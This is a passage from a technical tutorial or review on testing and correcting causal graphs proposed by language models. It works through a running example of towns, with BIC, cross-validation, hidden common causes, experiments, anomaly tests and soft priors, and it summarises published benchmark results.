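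Σ over towns [ln P(A) + ln P(M | A) + ln P(F | M) + ln P(I | M)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The total means little by itself because it has no baseline, as Eulig and colleagues point out. The difference between two graphs' totals on the same data is useful, and only variables whose parents differ between the graphs contribute to it.

Adding A → F cannot lower the total log-likelihood, because the smaller graph is the case of the larger one where the new coefficient is zero, and estimation uses the coefficient that fits best. In a linear model, a new parent raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²), where r is its partial correlation with the child given the other parents. For A → F, the increase is −200 × ln(1 − 0.0433²) = 0.38.

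Zhang and colleagues, who use BIC to score changes to a language model's graph, write it as

BIC = log-likelihood − (number of parameters / 2) × ln n

In this form a higher score is better, though some programs multiply it by −2 so that lower is better. With 400 towns, each parameter costs ½ ln 400, or about 3.0. For the five proposed edges, each tested with the other four in place, the results are:

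| Edge | Gain in log-likelihood | Cost | Effect of the edge on BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → M | 57.5 | 3.0 | +54.5 |
| M → I | 57.5 | 3.0 | +54.5 |
| M → F | 54.9 | 3.0 | +51.9 |
| A → F | 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.6 |
| I → F | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

BIC therefore rejects both surplus edges and keeps the three true ones. For a single linear edge, it works like a significance test whose level falls as the sample grows, from about 5.5 per cent with 40 towns to 1.4 per cent with 400 and 0.4 per cent with 4,000. If altitude had a direct influence with a partial correlation of 0.10, BIC would drop the edge in about two-thirds of samples of 400 towns, so a rejection by BIC does not show that an influence is negligible.

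The BIC penalty is much larger for probability tables. Suppose every variable has two values, and fuel use has temperature and four useless variables as parents. Removing any one of the five cuts the table from 32 rows to 16, which reduces the penalty by 48 points. Temperature raises the log-likelihood by only about 43, of which 8 is chance fit, so BIC would usually favour removing this true edge. Removing a useless parent improves the score far more, because it lowers the log-likelihood by only about 8. An analyst who scores all five edges once and deletes every one that fails may therefore lose temperature. Removing the worst edge first and then rescoring the rest avoids this.

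### Cross-validation

The other remedy is fresh data. When there are no new towns to collect, cross-validation makes each town serve as fresh data once:

1. Divide the 400 towns at random into five groups of 80.
2. Set one group aside and estimate every equation or table in the graph from the other 320 towns.
3. For each town in the group set aside, add up ln P(variable | parents) over all four variables.
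4. Repeat this for the other four groups and add the results.
5. Score the rival graph on the same groups and compare the totals.

With probability tables, the analyst should add a small number to every count before calculating the probabilities. Otherwise, one town with a combination of values that never occurred in the other 320 can get a probability of zero, which makes the graph's total score minus infinity.

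Step 3 scores every variable because scoring only one can favour a wrong graph. Suppose we judged graphs by how well they predict winter temperature from its parents. In the true graph, its only parent is altitude, which explains 25 per cent of the variation. A graph that adds fuel use and road ice as parents (F → M and I → M) explains 54 per cent, because both are effects of a cold winter and so help predict it. But that graph wrongly implies that altitude, fuel use and road ice are unrelated to each other. Over all four variables, the true graph beats a graph with no edges by 0.51 nats per town, and the wrong graph beats it by only 0.39.

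Held-out prediction is good at finding missing edges. Leaving fuel use with no parent raises the held-out loss by about 0.22 nats per town. Adding a useless coefficient raises it far less. When the coefficient is estimated from n towns, its estimate differs from the true value of zero by a small random amount, which adds an average of 1/(2n) nats per new town, or 1/800 with 400 towns. Forty useless coefficients together would add less than a quarter as much loss as that one missing edge.

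Such a small loss is easy to miss. In repeated samples of 400 towns, five-fold cross-validation would prefer the graph with a useless linear edge about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for BIC. In the sample used here, cross-validation would reject A → F on average, but about one in seven random divisions of the towns would favour the edge. With fresh data, it would take roughly 8,500 towns for the loss from A → F to be two standard errors from zero. Choosing the smaller graph is therefore sensible unless the larger one predicts clearly better.

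In *CausalGrade*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply cross-validation to one edge at a time. For an edge X → Y, they predict Y from all the other variables, with and without X, and record the percentage by which including X reduces the squared error. With linear regression in the towns, the reduction would be about 24 per cent for M → F and slightly below zero for A → F. But "all the other variables" can include a collider. If house size were one of the variables, it would seem to improve predictions of winter temperature by about 11 per cent given fuel use, the collider, although house size and winter temperature are unrelated. Zhong and colleagues use the measure as one of several pieces of evidence about each edge.

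### Bootstrap edge frequencies

The bootstrap shows how much a selected graph depends on which towns are in the sample. The analyst draws 400 towns with replacement from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and selects a graph from the resampled data. The analyst repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. An edge's bootstrap frequency is the share of the resulting graphs that contain it. Unlike asking the language model the same question many times, this procedure varies the data rather than the model's answers.

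If the analyst starts from the proposed towns graph in each resample and removes edges by BIC, the three true edges remain in practically every resample, A → F in about 6 per cent and I → F in about 1 per cent. These figures are not the probabilities that the edges are true. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the sample, so a useless edge remains in about 8 per cent of resamples on average, even though BIC accepts such an edge in only 1.4 per cent of original samples. More seriously, an error that comes from the set of variables recurs in every resample. If nobody had recorded temperature, I → F would remain in about 99 per cent of resamples.

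The frequency of a direction across resamples can be misleading. A program that breaks ties by column order may draw M → A in every resample even though both directions fit the data equally well. It is safer to count a direction only when every graph that is Markov equivalent to the one drawn shares it.

### What good prediction leaves undecided

Markov equivalent graphs predict observational data equally well. The graph in which road ice sets the winter temperature has the same BIC and held-out score as the true towns graph. Such graphs do make different predictions about experiments, which the checks of direction use. The graph that reverses M → F and adds A → F scores only 2.6 points below the true graph on BIC, and the whole gap comes from its one extra parameter.

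A false edge can also improve prediction. Without temperature records, I → F improves predictions of fuel use by about 0.03 nats per town, over 20 times the loss from adding a useless coefficient, because road ice carries information about the missing temperatures. Adding the edge would improve the BIC score by 8.7 points. If the records describe winters only as cold or mild, the whole proposed graph scores 2.9 points better on BIC than the true one under the usual linear model. Choosing the better-scoring graph is right in both cases for predicting fuel use, but it becomes a mistake when someone reads the arrows as causes and spends money on clearing ice to save fuel.

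### A clinical prediction task as evidence

When no reference graph exists, researchers sometimes judge a graph by how useful it is for a later task. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* for LLM-CR, their method for reconciling a language model's graph with one learned from data. They used 18 variables from the hospital records of 4,630 patients, about half of whom had lung cancer, and predicted the diagnosis from its parents in each graph. They rebuilt the graph within each of five folds using only the training patients.

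The table compares LLM-CR with LLM-CD, an earlier hybrid method, and PC, a standard program that learns graphs from independence tests. Precision and recall here refer to patients, not edges. AUC, another name for AUROC, measures how well the predicted risks separate patients with cancer from those without.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.812 | 0.535 |
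| LLM-CD | 0.573 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| LLM-CR | 0.569 | 0.539 | 1.000 | 0.784 |

LLM-CR had the highest AUC of the 11 methods tested, so its parents ranked patients best, but it was barely useful as a yes-or-no classifier. Its figures imply that it predicted cancer for every patient who had it and for about 2,000 of the 2,300 who didn't. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for predicting cancer in every patient. A better threshold might fix this. The AUC for PC is hard to reconcile with its other results, since drawing straight lines from its one reported operating point to the two ends of the ROC curve gives an area of 0.67.

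Even a perfect AUC would be little evidence that the arrows are correct. The task predicts one variable using only its parents in the graph, and this kind of scoring also made F → M and I → M look good in the towns. A graph that drew symptoms or treatments as causes of lung cancer could predict the diagnosis very well. Batool and colleagues say that the task evaluates the parent set "rather than causal correctness". The comparison also doesn't include a model that uses all 17 other variables without a graph, so it does not show that having a graph helped.

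### Leave-one-variable-out

Withholding variables instead of towns makes prediction a harder test of causal claims. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda, Faller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to predict the relationship between two variables, X and Y, without ever using them together. A discovery program learns one graph from the data without Y and another from the data without X. Sometimes the arrows in the two graphs show that no edge joins X and Y. The parents of X and Y should then account for any correlation between them, provided no hidden common cause links either variable to its parents. The analyst learns to predict Y from those parents in the data without X, applies the prediction in the data without Y, and compares the correlation between X and the predicted Y with the real correlation between X and Y.

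For altitude and fuel use, temperature is the only parent that matters, so the prediction is (−0.50) × (−0.60) = 0.30, close to the observed 0.33. The match is informative because the two correlations with temperature would, on their own, allow any value from −0.39 to 0.99. Schkoda and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data on X and Y separately cannot in general determine even the sign of their correlation.

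They also give a baseline, the error from using randomly chosen variables in place of the parents. In the towns, the random choice would be temperature or road ice. Road ice gives a prediction of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.08, so the average of the two predictions is 0.19, which misses by 0.14 instead of 0.03.

In simulations, the prediction error rose with the number of mistakes in the learned graphs. The method found no pair to test in 23 per cent of runs with one discovery program and 3 per cent with another. Even when it finds some pairs, it can miss others. In the towns, it can test altitude with fuel use and altitude with road ice, but not fuel use with road ice, because the two learned graphs would look the same with or without an arrow between fuel use and road ice.

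The published test evaluates a discovery program, not a single graph. One way to apply it to a language model's graph is to work out what that graph implies for each shorter list of variables. But the prediction then only checks independences that the graph already implies, and it skips every pair the graph connects. In the proposed towns graph, the only pair left is altitude and road ice. The prediction of 0.25 for that pair is exactly right, so the graph passes despite its two false edges. (A variant for linear models with non-normal noise can also test connected pairs, but it needs coefficients as well as arrows.) The other way is to prompt the language model again for each shorter list, which takes one prompt per variable and tests the model's answers as a set.

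### Self-compatibility

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, also run a discovery program on different subsets of the variables, but compare the graphs directly. They work out what the full graph implies for each subset. A directed path through an omitted variable becomes an arrow, and an omitted common cause becomes a two-headed arrow. The graphical score is the average structural Hamming distance between these implied graphs and the ones the program learns from the subsets. A second score, for linear models, measures how often the graphs differ on the effect of one variable on another.

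If a program's assumptions hold and there are enough data, its graphs should agree with each other. Across 100 simulated datasets, the second score had a partial correlation of 0.52 with the distance to the true graph, controlling for the number of edges in the true graph. When Faller and colleagues used the score to choose between two settings of the program, they chose the better or an equally good one 72 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues later compared the graphical score with their own method on 500 simulated tasks, using each to choose among five candidate graphs. They found the best candidate in 48.4 per cent of tasks with the graphical score and 54.4 per cent with their own method. The candidates came from applying five thresholds to one set of edge probabilities, so much of the task was choosing the right number of edges.

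Faller and colleagues state that the method does not falsify particular graphs, since a program can return the true graph for all the variables and still return a contradictory one for a subset. They also give no threshold for a good enough score. A program can be perfectly consistent without learning anything. Their example is a program that sorts the variables by a simple rule, joins every pair and adds a hidden common cause for each pair.

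A language model that makes the same mistake every time would also pass. Suppose it proposes A → F whether or not temperature is on the list. The edge is correct only when temperature is left off, but the full graph implies A → F for the shorter list with or without the false edge, so the answers never conflict. They would conflict if the model left out A → I when temperature was missing, because the full graph implies that altitude then affects ice directly.

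*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) adapts the idea to answers about pairs of variables. In one version, a language model gives a causal order and a number for the total effect within each pair. These numbers determine one linear model of all the variables. That model should leave less correlation unexplained than the separate pairs do, because it includes common causes that each pair omits. The score is the sum of squared unexplained correlations in the pairs minus the same sum in the full model, and a negative score counts against the answers.

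This test can catch the error behind I → F. Suppose the language model's estimates of every other total effect are right, but its estimate of road ice's effect on fuel use is 0.30, their full correlation. Taken alone, this effect accounts for the whole correlation, so the error for the pair is zero. In the full model, part of temperature's effect of −0.60 on fuel use would run through ice, leaving −0.45 for the direct arrow. Temperature would then add (−0.50) × (−0.45) = 0.225 to the correlation between ice and fuel use, for a total of 0.525, but the actual correlation is 0.30. The score is 0 − 0.225² = −0.05. With the correct effect of zero, it would be +0.09, and any claimed effect below about 0.17 would still pass. The test cannot catch A → F, because altitude's total effect on fuel use is real.

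Jahn and Janzing tried this on seven country-level indicators, including literacy, income and life expectancy. Many language models had negative average scores even though their prompts included the correlations, while effects chosen at random scored positively. More capable models tended to do better.

Some answers state only whether an effect or a hidden common cause exists. Graphs built from such answers are compatible only if they have an edge from every variable to each of its descendants, like the graph a perfect expert gives when asked about pairs. Answers about the towns can therefore pass only if they include A → F. On the country indicators, only one graph built from such answers was fully compatible, and it had an edge between every pair of variables.

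## Checking direction and hidden common causes

Reversed edges, and edges between variables that share an unmeasured cause, can pass every check described so far. A graph with a reversed edge may fit the data exactly as well as the true graph, because the two can be Markov equivalent.

Suppose nobody recorded temperature in the 400 towns, making it a hidden common cause of road ice and fuel use. Holding altitude fixed reduces the correlation between ice and fuel use only from 0.30 to 0.24 (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.33). The three-way rule with bounds of ±0.10 therefore now counts I → F as supported.

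### More data makes this error more likely

Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, work out how strong a dependence a hidden cause must create before a score prefers a graph with a false edge. They study a Bayesian score for linear models with normal noise, which behaves like BIC in large samples. With N observations, the false edge wins when the partial correlation given the other parents is larger than

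ρc = √(1 − N^(−1/N)) ≈ √(ln N / N)

| Towns | Partial correlation at which the false edge wins |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 |

At 0.24, I → F would win with only about 75 towns. A larger sample protects against chance but not against a missing variable. For example, a weaker hidden cause that left a partial correlation of 0.08 would usually produce no false edge with 400 towns but would produce one with 4,000.

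The score can also favour one direction of the false edge. Ghosh and colleagues show that it is higher for the arrow into whichever variable has parents that explain more of its variance. Suppose the analysis omits altitude but includes house size, which has a correlation of 0.40 with fuel use and none with road ice. With 400 towns, I → F then scores 3.8 points higher than F → I, odds of about 45 to 1, because F → I would imply a correlation between house size and road ice that the data don't show. The data rule out F → I, but they are not evidence for I → F, because a hidden cause explains them equally well.

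Ghosh and colleagues distinguish silent failures, in which the false edge and the true edges around it all get high probabilities, from noisy ones, in which the true edges get low probabilities. The difference depends on colliders. In the house-size example, the false edge from road ice to fuel use creates a collider at fuel use. This also settles the direction of the true edge from house size to fuel use, so the failure is silent. With only altitude, fuel use and road ice, the false edge completes a triangle, and the failure is noisy because all six ways of directing the triangle's arrows score the same.

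They tested this on random five-variable graphs with 5,000 observations each, few enough variables to score every possible DAG:

| Colliders near the affected pair | True edges, no hidden cause | True edges, hidden cause | False edge, hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some, and one direction of the false edge keeps or adds to them | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Some, and both directions reduce them | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
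| None, and one direction creates some | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| None, and neither direction creates any | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The figures are average probabilities. In the first and third rows, an analyst would see a high-probability graph and have no reason to suspect the false edge. The results cover only linear models with one hidden cause of two variables, but the problem is general, because a score that compares only DAGs over the recorded variables leaves out the possibility that a variable is missing.

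Some programs allow that answer. FCI, an established method based on independence tests, would draw the arrowhead at fuel use in the house-size example but leave the other end of the edge open, meaning either ice affects fuel use or something unmeasured affects both. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) fits a model with hidden common causes to data on 61 genes in melanoma cells. The model predicted held-out cells better than an earlier method, NODAGS, in all three conditions, but the gap clearly exceeded the variation between trials in only one.

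### What else can be checked

The remaining checks need information from outside the table of correlations. The last two columns give their usual result for a reversed edge, F → M, and for I → F when nobody recorded temperature:

| Check | What it needs | F → M | I → F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Control over the supposed cause, or an accident that changes it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Time order | Dated records, closer together than the delay | Often catches it | Usually misses it |
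| Known impossibilities | A firm rule about what cannot cause what | Catches it if other arrows fix the direction | Misses it |
| Noise and functional form | Curved relations, or noise that is not bell-shaped | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Stability across settings | Groups that differ in the cause but not in how it acts | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Negative control | An outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect | Not designed for it | Can catch it |
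| Extreme event | One anomaly, and some idea of where it began | Can catch it | Can catch it |

### Experiments

An arrow from X to Y implies that changing X changes Y, and the fitted graph also implies by how much. When temperature is left out, regressing fuel use on altitude and ice gives ice a coefficient of 0.23. According to that graph, if councils spread enough extra salt to reduce icy days by one standard deviation, fuel use should fall by 0.23 standard deviations. If ice and fuel use are related only because temperature causes both, fuel use should not change. Choosing the towns that get extra salt by coin flip prevents cold winters from influencing the choice.

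Detecting a change of 0.23 with 80 per cent power takes about 580 towns, half of them salted. If fuel use in consecutive years correlates at 0.9, adjusting for the previous year's figure reduces the number to about 110. The size of the change also matters, because a fall of 0.05 would mean that ice has some effect but a hidden cause accounts for most of the correlation.

A natural intervention can replace the experiment if it changes X for reasons unrelated to Y. For example, a strike at a salt depot would leave some towns with icier roads than the weather alone would cause. A salt shortage caused by a hard winter would not work, because the winter also affects fuel use.

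Experiments can also distinguish between graphs that observational data cannot. Suppose a lottery set fuel rations in some towns, keeping the average and spread of fuel use unchanged. Under M → F, temperature and fuel use would be unrelated in those towns, while under F → M they would still correlate at −0.60. Each lottery town would favour the true direction by an average of 0.34 nats, so ten towns would give odds of about 30 to 1. The score must leave out the term for fuel use in the lottery towns, because the lottery set it. *CauScientist*, which accepts a language model's changes to a graph only if they improve such a score, notes that an ordinary likelihood would be wrong for data that mix observations and experiments.

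An indirect edge such as A → F usually passes an experimental check unless the experiment also holds temperature fixed. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) gives a single illustrative case, using a simulated chain of genes and one irrelevant gene. A language model alone added shortcut edges, while a system that chose its own experiments recovered the chain exactly.

### Graphs scored on gene and protein experiments

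Cell biology has the largest collections of experiments for scoring causal graphs, because laboratories can suppress hundreds of genes one at a time and measure what happens to the others.

Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) used such data to test a language model in *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*. They asked the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for the probability that one gene affects another, for all 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 cancer-related genes. They counted an effect as real if suppressing the first gene significantly changed the activity of the second. The model's AUROC was 0.587 with a plain prompt. The highest AUROC, 0.625, came from a prompt that also described the type of cancer and the measurement. These scores are better than chance, but far too low to justify accepting individual edges.

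Adding extracts from the scientific literature made the model's answers worse in nearly every version of the prompt. Newsham and colleagues found no significant association between whether the literature mentions a pair and whether the experiment showed an effect (p = 0.21). Recall from text is therefore a poor guide in this setting for a small model, though larger ones may do better. The question and the experiment concern total effects, so the study does not test whether the model can recognise direct effects.

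Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, scored graphs that programs had learned from data. They compared a gene's descendants in the graph with the genes that changed when that gene was suppressed, which should match if the graph is right. In the towns example, the true graph has five cause-descendant pairs. The proposed graph has those five plus road ice and fuel use, so its precision would be 5/6 and its recall 1. The score penalises I → F but not A → F, because fuel use is a descendant of altitude with or without that edge.

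On simulated data without measurement noise, several programs recovered small networks well. On real melanoma cells, many scored close to random, and they disagreed with each other. Among the graphs covering all 221 genes, the two most similar shared only 4.8 per cent of the edges found in either. The best scores came from a simple method that draws an edge wherever suppressing one gene changes the average activity of another. It scored well partly because it uses the same kind of change that the score measures, and on simulated data it produced false edges for indirect effects.

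Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) found in *CausalBench* that programs given experimental data did no better on real cells than programs given only observations. They think this is partly because the methods cope poorly with so many genes. So experiments can settle the direction of an edge, but a program may not make good use of them.

Testing on a new intervention avoids some of the circularity. *Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks* describes a public contest on protein signalling in breast cancer cells, in which contestants had to produce 32 networks, one for each combination of four cell lines and eight stimuli. The organisers withheld the data for one inhibitor, a drug that blocks particular proteins, and evaluated 73 methods. *DREAMTools* explains that the organisers scored the networks on the withheld data because there was no reference graph for the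 real cells. An analyst can test a language model's graph the same way by withholding the data from one experiment until the graph is final.

Pooling several experiments can create false edges. If one batch of cells has higher levels of two unrelated proteins, the proteins correlate in the combined data because the batch acts as a hidden common cause. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* re-analysed a well-known set of protein measurements from immune cells. Replacing one of two observational experiments with an interventional one revealed more true edges, and learning a separate network from each experiment, then combining the networks, reduced the number of false edges.

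### Time order and impossible causes

If a change in fuel use always follows a change in temperature, F → M is hard to defend. To show this order, the measurements must be closer together in time than the delay between cause and effect. In the protein contest, the first two measurements were five minutes apart, so if one protein acted on another within a minute, both changes would first appear in the same sample. Annual totals for the towns have the same problem.

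Time order seldom reveals a hidden common cause. A cold week in January puts ice on the roads immediately and raises the fuel bill that arrives in February. The ice comes first and would help predict the bill, but it does not affect the bill.

Some directions are impossible whatever the data look like. Occupation cannot cause age, and road ice cannot cause altitude. One such rule can settle the direction of several arrows. Three other graphs are Markov equivalent to the true towns graph, and each has an arrow into altitude. The rule that nothing on the list causes altitude therefore leaves only the true graph.

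The rule works less well while surplus edges remain. With A → F still in the graph, M → F and F → M fit equally well even if nothing causes altitude, because the three variables form a triangle, so it is better to remove indirect edges before settling directions. The analyst should also limit the rules to facts about time, physics or definitions, since a rule that merely sounds plausible may repeat the language model's mistake.

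### Noise, settings and negative controls

The scatter in the data sometimes reveals the causal direction. Suppose winter temperature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and fuel use equals minus the temperature plus a random amount, also spread evenly between −1 and 1. At any temperature, fuel use varies over a range of 2. But the range of possible temperatures depends on fuel use. A town with fuel use of 0 could have any temperature from −1 to 1, while a town with fuel use of 2 must have a temperature of −1. So only M → F, the direction from temperature to fuel use, can be written as a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of it.

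If temperature is hidden in this example, neither direction between ice and fuel use has independent noise, which is a useful sign of a possible hidden common cause. This can also happen when the analyst chooses the wrong form for the relation. The whole method fails for linear relations with bell-shaped noise, as in the 400 towns, because the scatter then looks the same in both directions.

Comparing settings can help when the noise does not. If a second region's winters are one standard deviation warmer and temperature drives fuel use in the same way there, average fuel use is 0.60 standard deviations lower, as the regression from the first region predicts. A regression of temperature on fuel use would predict that the second region is warmer by 0.36 standard deviations instead of 1. If the records lacked temperature, a regression of fuel use on road ice would predict a fall in fuel use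 of 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.60.

But real causes can act differently in different places. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* shows that the effects of inhibiting proteins depend on the cells' biological background. Similarly, the second region might have better-insulated houses, which would change the effect of cold on fuel use. An unstable relation is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the arrow is false.

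A negative control is an outcome that X cannot affect but that the suspected hidden cause can. Burst water pipes are a negative control for road ice, since cold weather bursts pipes but icy roads don't. If burst pipes correlate at −0.40 with temperature, their partial correlation with road ice given altitude is 0.16, with a p-value of about 0.002 in 400 towns. Because road ice can't burst pipes, this correlation would be a reason to doubt that road ice raises fuel use, as a hidden cause may explain that link too. A lack of correlation is reassuring only if the control responds to the same hidden cause.

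### What one extreme event can reveal

The outlier tests of Orchard and colleagues rest on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They measure how extreme a value is by its score

S = −ln P(a value at least this extreme)

and also calculate a conditional score, which uses the probability given the variable's parents in the graph. If the graph is right, a large conditional score should appear only where the anomaly began. Elsewhere, the conditional scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Leaving out the variable where the anomaly began, an analyst can test the largest of the other L scores with

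p = 1 − (1 − e^(−S_max))^L

Other versions test the sum of the scores, how many exceed a threshold, or their whole distribution. The largest score is best for finding one serious error, while the sum is better when many parts of the graph are somewhat wrong.

Suppose a town at average altitude has a winter five standard deviations colder than usual. Its fuel use is three standard deviations above average and its road ice 2.5, exactly as the true coefficients predict. The graph with F → M and A → F passed every independence test, but in that graph fuel use depends only on altitude. Since the town's altitude is average, the chance of such high fuel use is about 0.0015. Because there are three variables to check besides temperature, p rises to 0.004, and the test rejects the graph. If the winter were only three standard deviations colder than usual, p would be 0.16, so the event must be strong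 for the test to reject the graph.

The same event could provide evidence against I → F in records without temperature. If the anomaly began in road ice, the graph predicts fuel use only 0.6 standard deviations above average, too little to explain the observed 3 (p = 0.017). If it began in fuel use, the graph leaves the ice anomaly unexplained (p = 0.02). When the analyst knows only that the anomaly began in one variable, Orchard and colleagues repeat the test leaving out each variable in turn and keep the largest p-value. Here that is 0.02, so the graph fails. The test does not show which arrow is wrong or that temperature is missing.

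A reversed edge is easier to detect when anomalies fade more as they spread. In a linear model with normal noise, Orchard and colleagues show that the squared correlation between two variables limits how much of an anomaly carries over from one to the other. For temperature and fuel use, it is 0.36. If an anomaly reaches temperature and passes on to fuel use, a graph whose only arrow into temperature is F → M leaves at least 64 per cent of temperature's score unexplained on average. If fuel use followed temperature almost perfectly, almost none of the score would be unexplained, and the test would have little power.

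In simulations with 20 variables, 1,000 ordinary records and a single anomaly, the tests rejected graphs with more errors more often. Stronger anomalies increased the tests' power, and not knowing where the anomaly began reduced it only slightly.

The tests need continuous variables and reliable estimates of how each variable normally depends on its parents. These estimates are weakest at extreme values, where ordinary records are scarce. This may be why the conditional tests rejected even the accepted graph of the light experiment slightly too often. A simpler version compares each variable's own score with its parents' scores and needs no conditional estimates, but its guarantee holds only if the graph has no loops even when arrow directions are ignored. Surplus edges often create such loops, so a language model's graph will usually need the conditional version.

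If the analyst searches the records for the most anomalous town and then tests the graph on it, the p-values will be too small. Using an independent weather report to identify the freak winter would avoid this problem.

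## Correcting the graph without trusting either source too much

The checks produce findings about individual edges, and different findings call for different actions:

| Finding | Action | Example from the towns |
|---|---|---|
| The data support the edge | Keep it, then check its direction and look for hidden common causes | M → F |
| No support, and enough data to show that any influence is small | Remove it, then retest the other edges into the same variable | I → F |
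| No support, but too few data to rule out an influence that matters | Keep it, marked as uncertain, or collect more data | A → F |
| An implied independence fails | Look for a missing edge, a hidden common cause or a crude measurement | Road ice and fuel use, if nobody recorded temperature |
| Both directions fit the data | Leave the edge undirected, apply a firm rule or run an experiment | A → M, until someone rules out causes of altitude |

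I → F belongs in the second row only before the correction for testing five edges. After it, I → F is undecided too.

An undecided edge matters only if the answer depends on it. The total effect of altitude on fuel use is 0.33 with A → F in the graph and 0.30 without it. Someone who needs the total effect can report both values.

### Judging the repaired graph on new data

Once an analyst has changed a graph to fit a dataset, the analyst can no longer use that dataset to test it. Suppose a larger proposed graph has 40 useless edges, and the analyst tests each one on 400 towns and deletes those that are not significant at the 5 per cent level. About two survive by chance. Retesting them on the same towns gives the same p-values, so they pass again. In 400 new towns, each would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The survivors also look stronger than they are, with partial correlations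 that average about 0.12 in size although the true values are zero.

Adding an arrow after a failed independence test removes that test, so the repaired graph can pass every remaining test even if the new arrows are wrong.

The simplest remedy is to repair the graph on half the records and evaluate it on the other half. With 200 towns in each half, the confidence interval for a partial correlation widens from about ±0.10 to ±0.14, so more edges stay undecided. Cross-validation wastes less data, but the analyst must repeat the whole repair within each fold. Tuning a method on the graphs later used to evaluate it is a less obvious kind of reuse. Batool and colleagues avoided this by choosing their method's settings on one benchmark, the Sachs protein network, and keeping them fixed for the others.

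When a language model is given test results, the graph it proposes also depends on the data. If it drops A → F after being given a test result that altitude and fuel use are independent given temperature, that result is no longer evidence for the revised graph.

### Hard constraints, soft priors and starting points

An analyst can give proposed edges to a learning program in three ways. A hard constraint requires or forbids an edge regardless of the data. A wrong constraint can also force further false edges into the graph, as in the quasi-circles described earlier. A soft prior adds a bonus to the score of any graph that contains the edge. A starting point only determines where the search begins, and the program then scores the edge like any other.

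For a soft prior, the bonus should be the logarithm of the prior odds, because a BIC difference is itself an approximate log odds. Suppose a language model gives A → F a probability of 90 per cent. The odds are 9 to 1, so the bonus is ln 9 = 2.2. With 400 towns, adding A → F changes BIC by −2.6, and the total is

−2.6 + 2.2 = −0.4

so the program leaves the edge out. At 95 per cent the bonus is ln 19 = 2.9, the total is +0.3, and the false edge goes in. The break-even probability is about 93 per cent.

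More towns would overrule the 95 per cent, but slowly. A useless edge raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, however many towns there are, while the BIC penalty grows only as ½ ln n. The penalty wins on average once n exceeds about 2.7 times the square of the odds. It takes far less data to correct a model that wrongly denies a true edge, because the evidence for a true edge grows in proportion to n:

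| Probability the model gives its wrong answer | Size of the prior term | Towns needed to remove a useless edge | Towns needed to restore M → F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 220 | 25 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 980 | 30 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 27,000 | 40 |

Soft priors are therefore most dangerous for surplus edges.

The model's stated probability is also the wrong prior, because models assign a probability of at least 80 per cent to most of their false edges. A better prior is the share of proposed edges that turned out to be true on similar graphs. For the larger models on the COVID network, that share was 41 per cent, which gives ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.4, a small penalty instead of a bonus.

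If a language model's number is a genuine prior probability, Bayes' theorem requires adding it to the score from the data, and the prior should matter less as data accumulate. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject all soft priors on the grounds that the two quantities belong to different probability spaces and that adding them is mathematically wrong. But they are right that the number often isn't a probability and that the scales can clash. For example, if a program used the average log-likelihood per town instead of the total, M → F would gain about 0.14 instead of 55, and a bonus of 2.9 would outweigh the data however many towns there were. Wu and colleagues also note that some scores, such as BDeu, already contain a prior.

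In the towns example, A → M and M → A have the same BIC at any sample size, so the data can't correct a prior about the direction of this edge. Even a prior of 51 per cent decides the direction, and more data won't change it. The search's starting graph also decides the direction if it already includes the edge, because reversing the edge wouldn't improve the score.

### Letting the language model revise the graph

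In *DMCD*, the language model makes the final decision after receiving test results. GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the variables' names, descriptions and units. A program then tests every pair of variables in the draft for independence. It lists pairs that appear dependent although the graph implies they are independent, and connected pairs that show little sign of dependence. The model uses this list to revise the graph, but it may keep an edge if it rates the evidence against that edge as weak or unstable.

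DMCD had the highest F1 in each of three groups of real-world benchmarks. On seven versions of computer-monitoring data, it scored between 0.42 and 0.82, while the best of the other methods scored between 0.27 and 0.45. The other two results are less impressive. On six environmental variables from Fluxnet, DMCD scored 0.751 and the next best method 0.500. But DMCD's error rates imply that the reference graph has 9 edges and that DMCD's final graphs averaged 14.7 out of a possible 15, so about six false edges remained regardless of what the tests flagged. A graph that joined every pair of variables in the right causal order would have scored 0.75.

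On data from the Tennessee Eastman simulated chemical plant, DMCD's F1 was 0.209, against 0.176 for the next best method. The other methods' scores imply that the reference graph has 32 edges, so an empty graph would have a distance of 32 from it, lower than DMCD's 44.3. The DMCD paper reports no score for the first draft, so readers can't tell how much the tests improved it.

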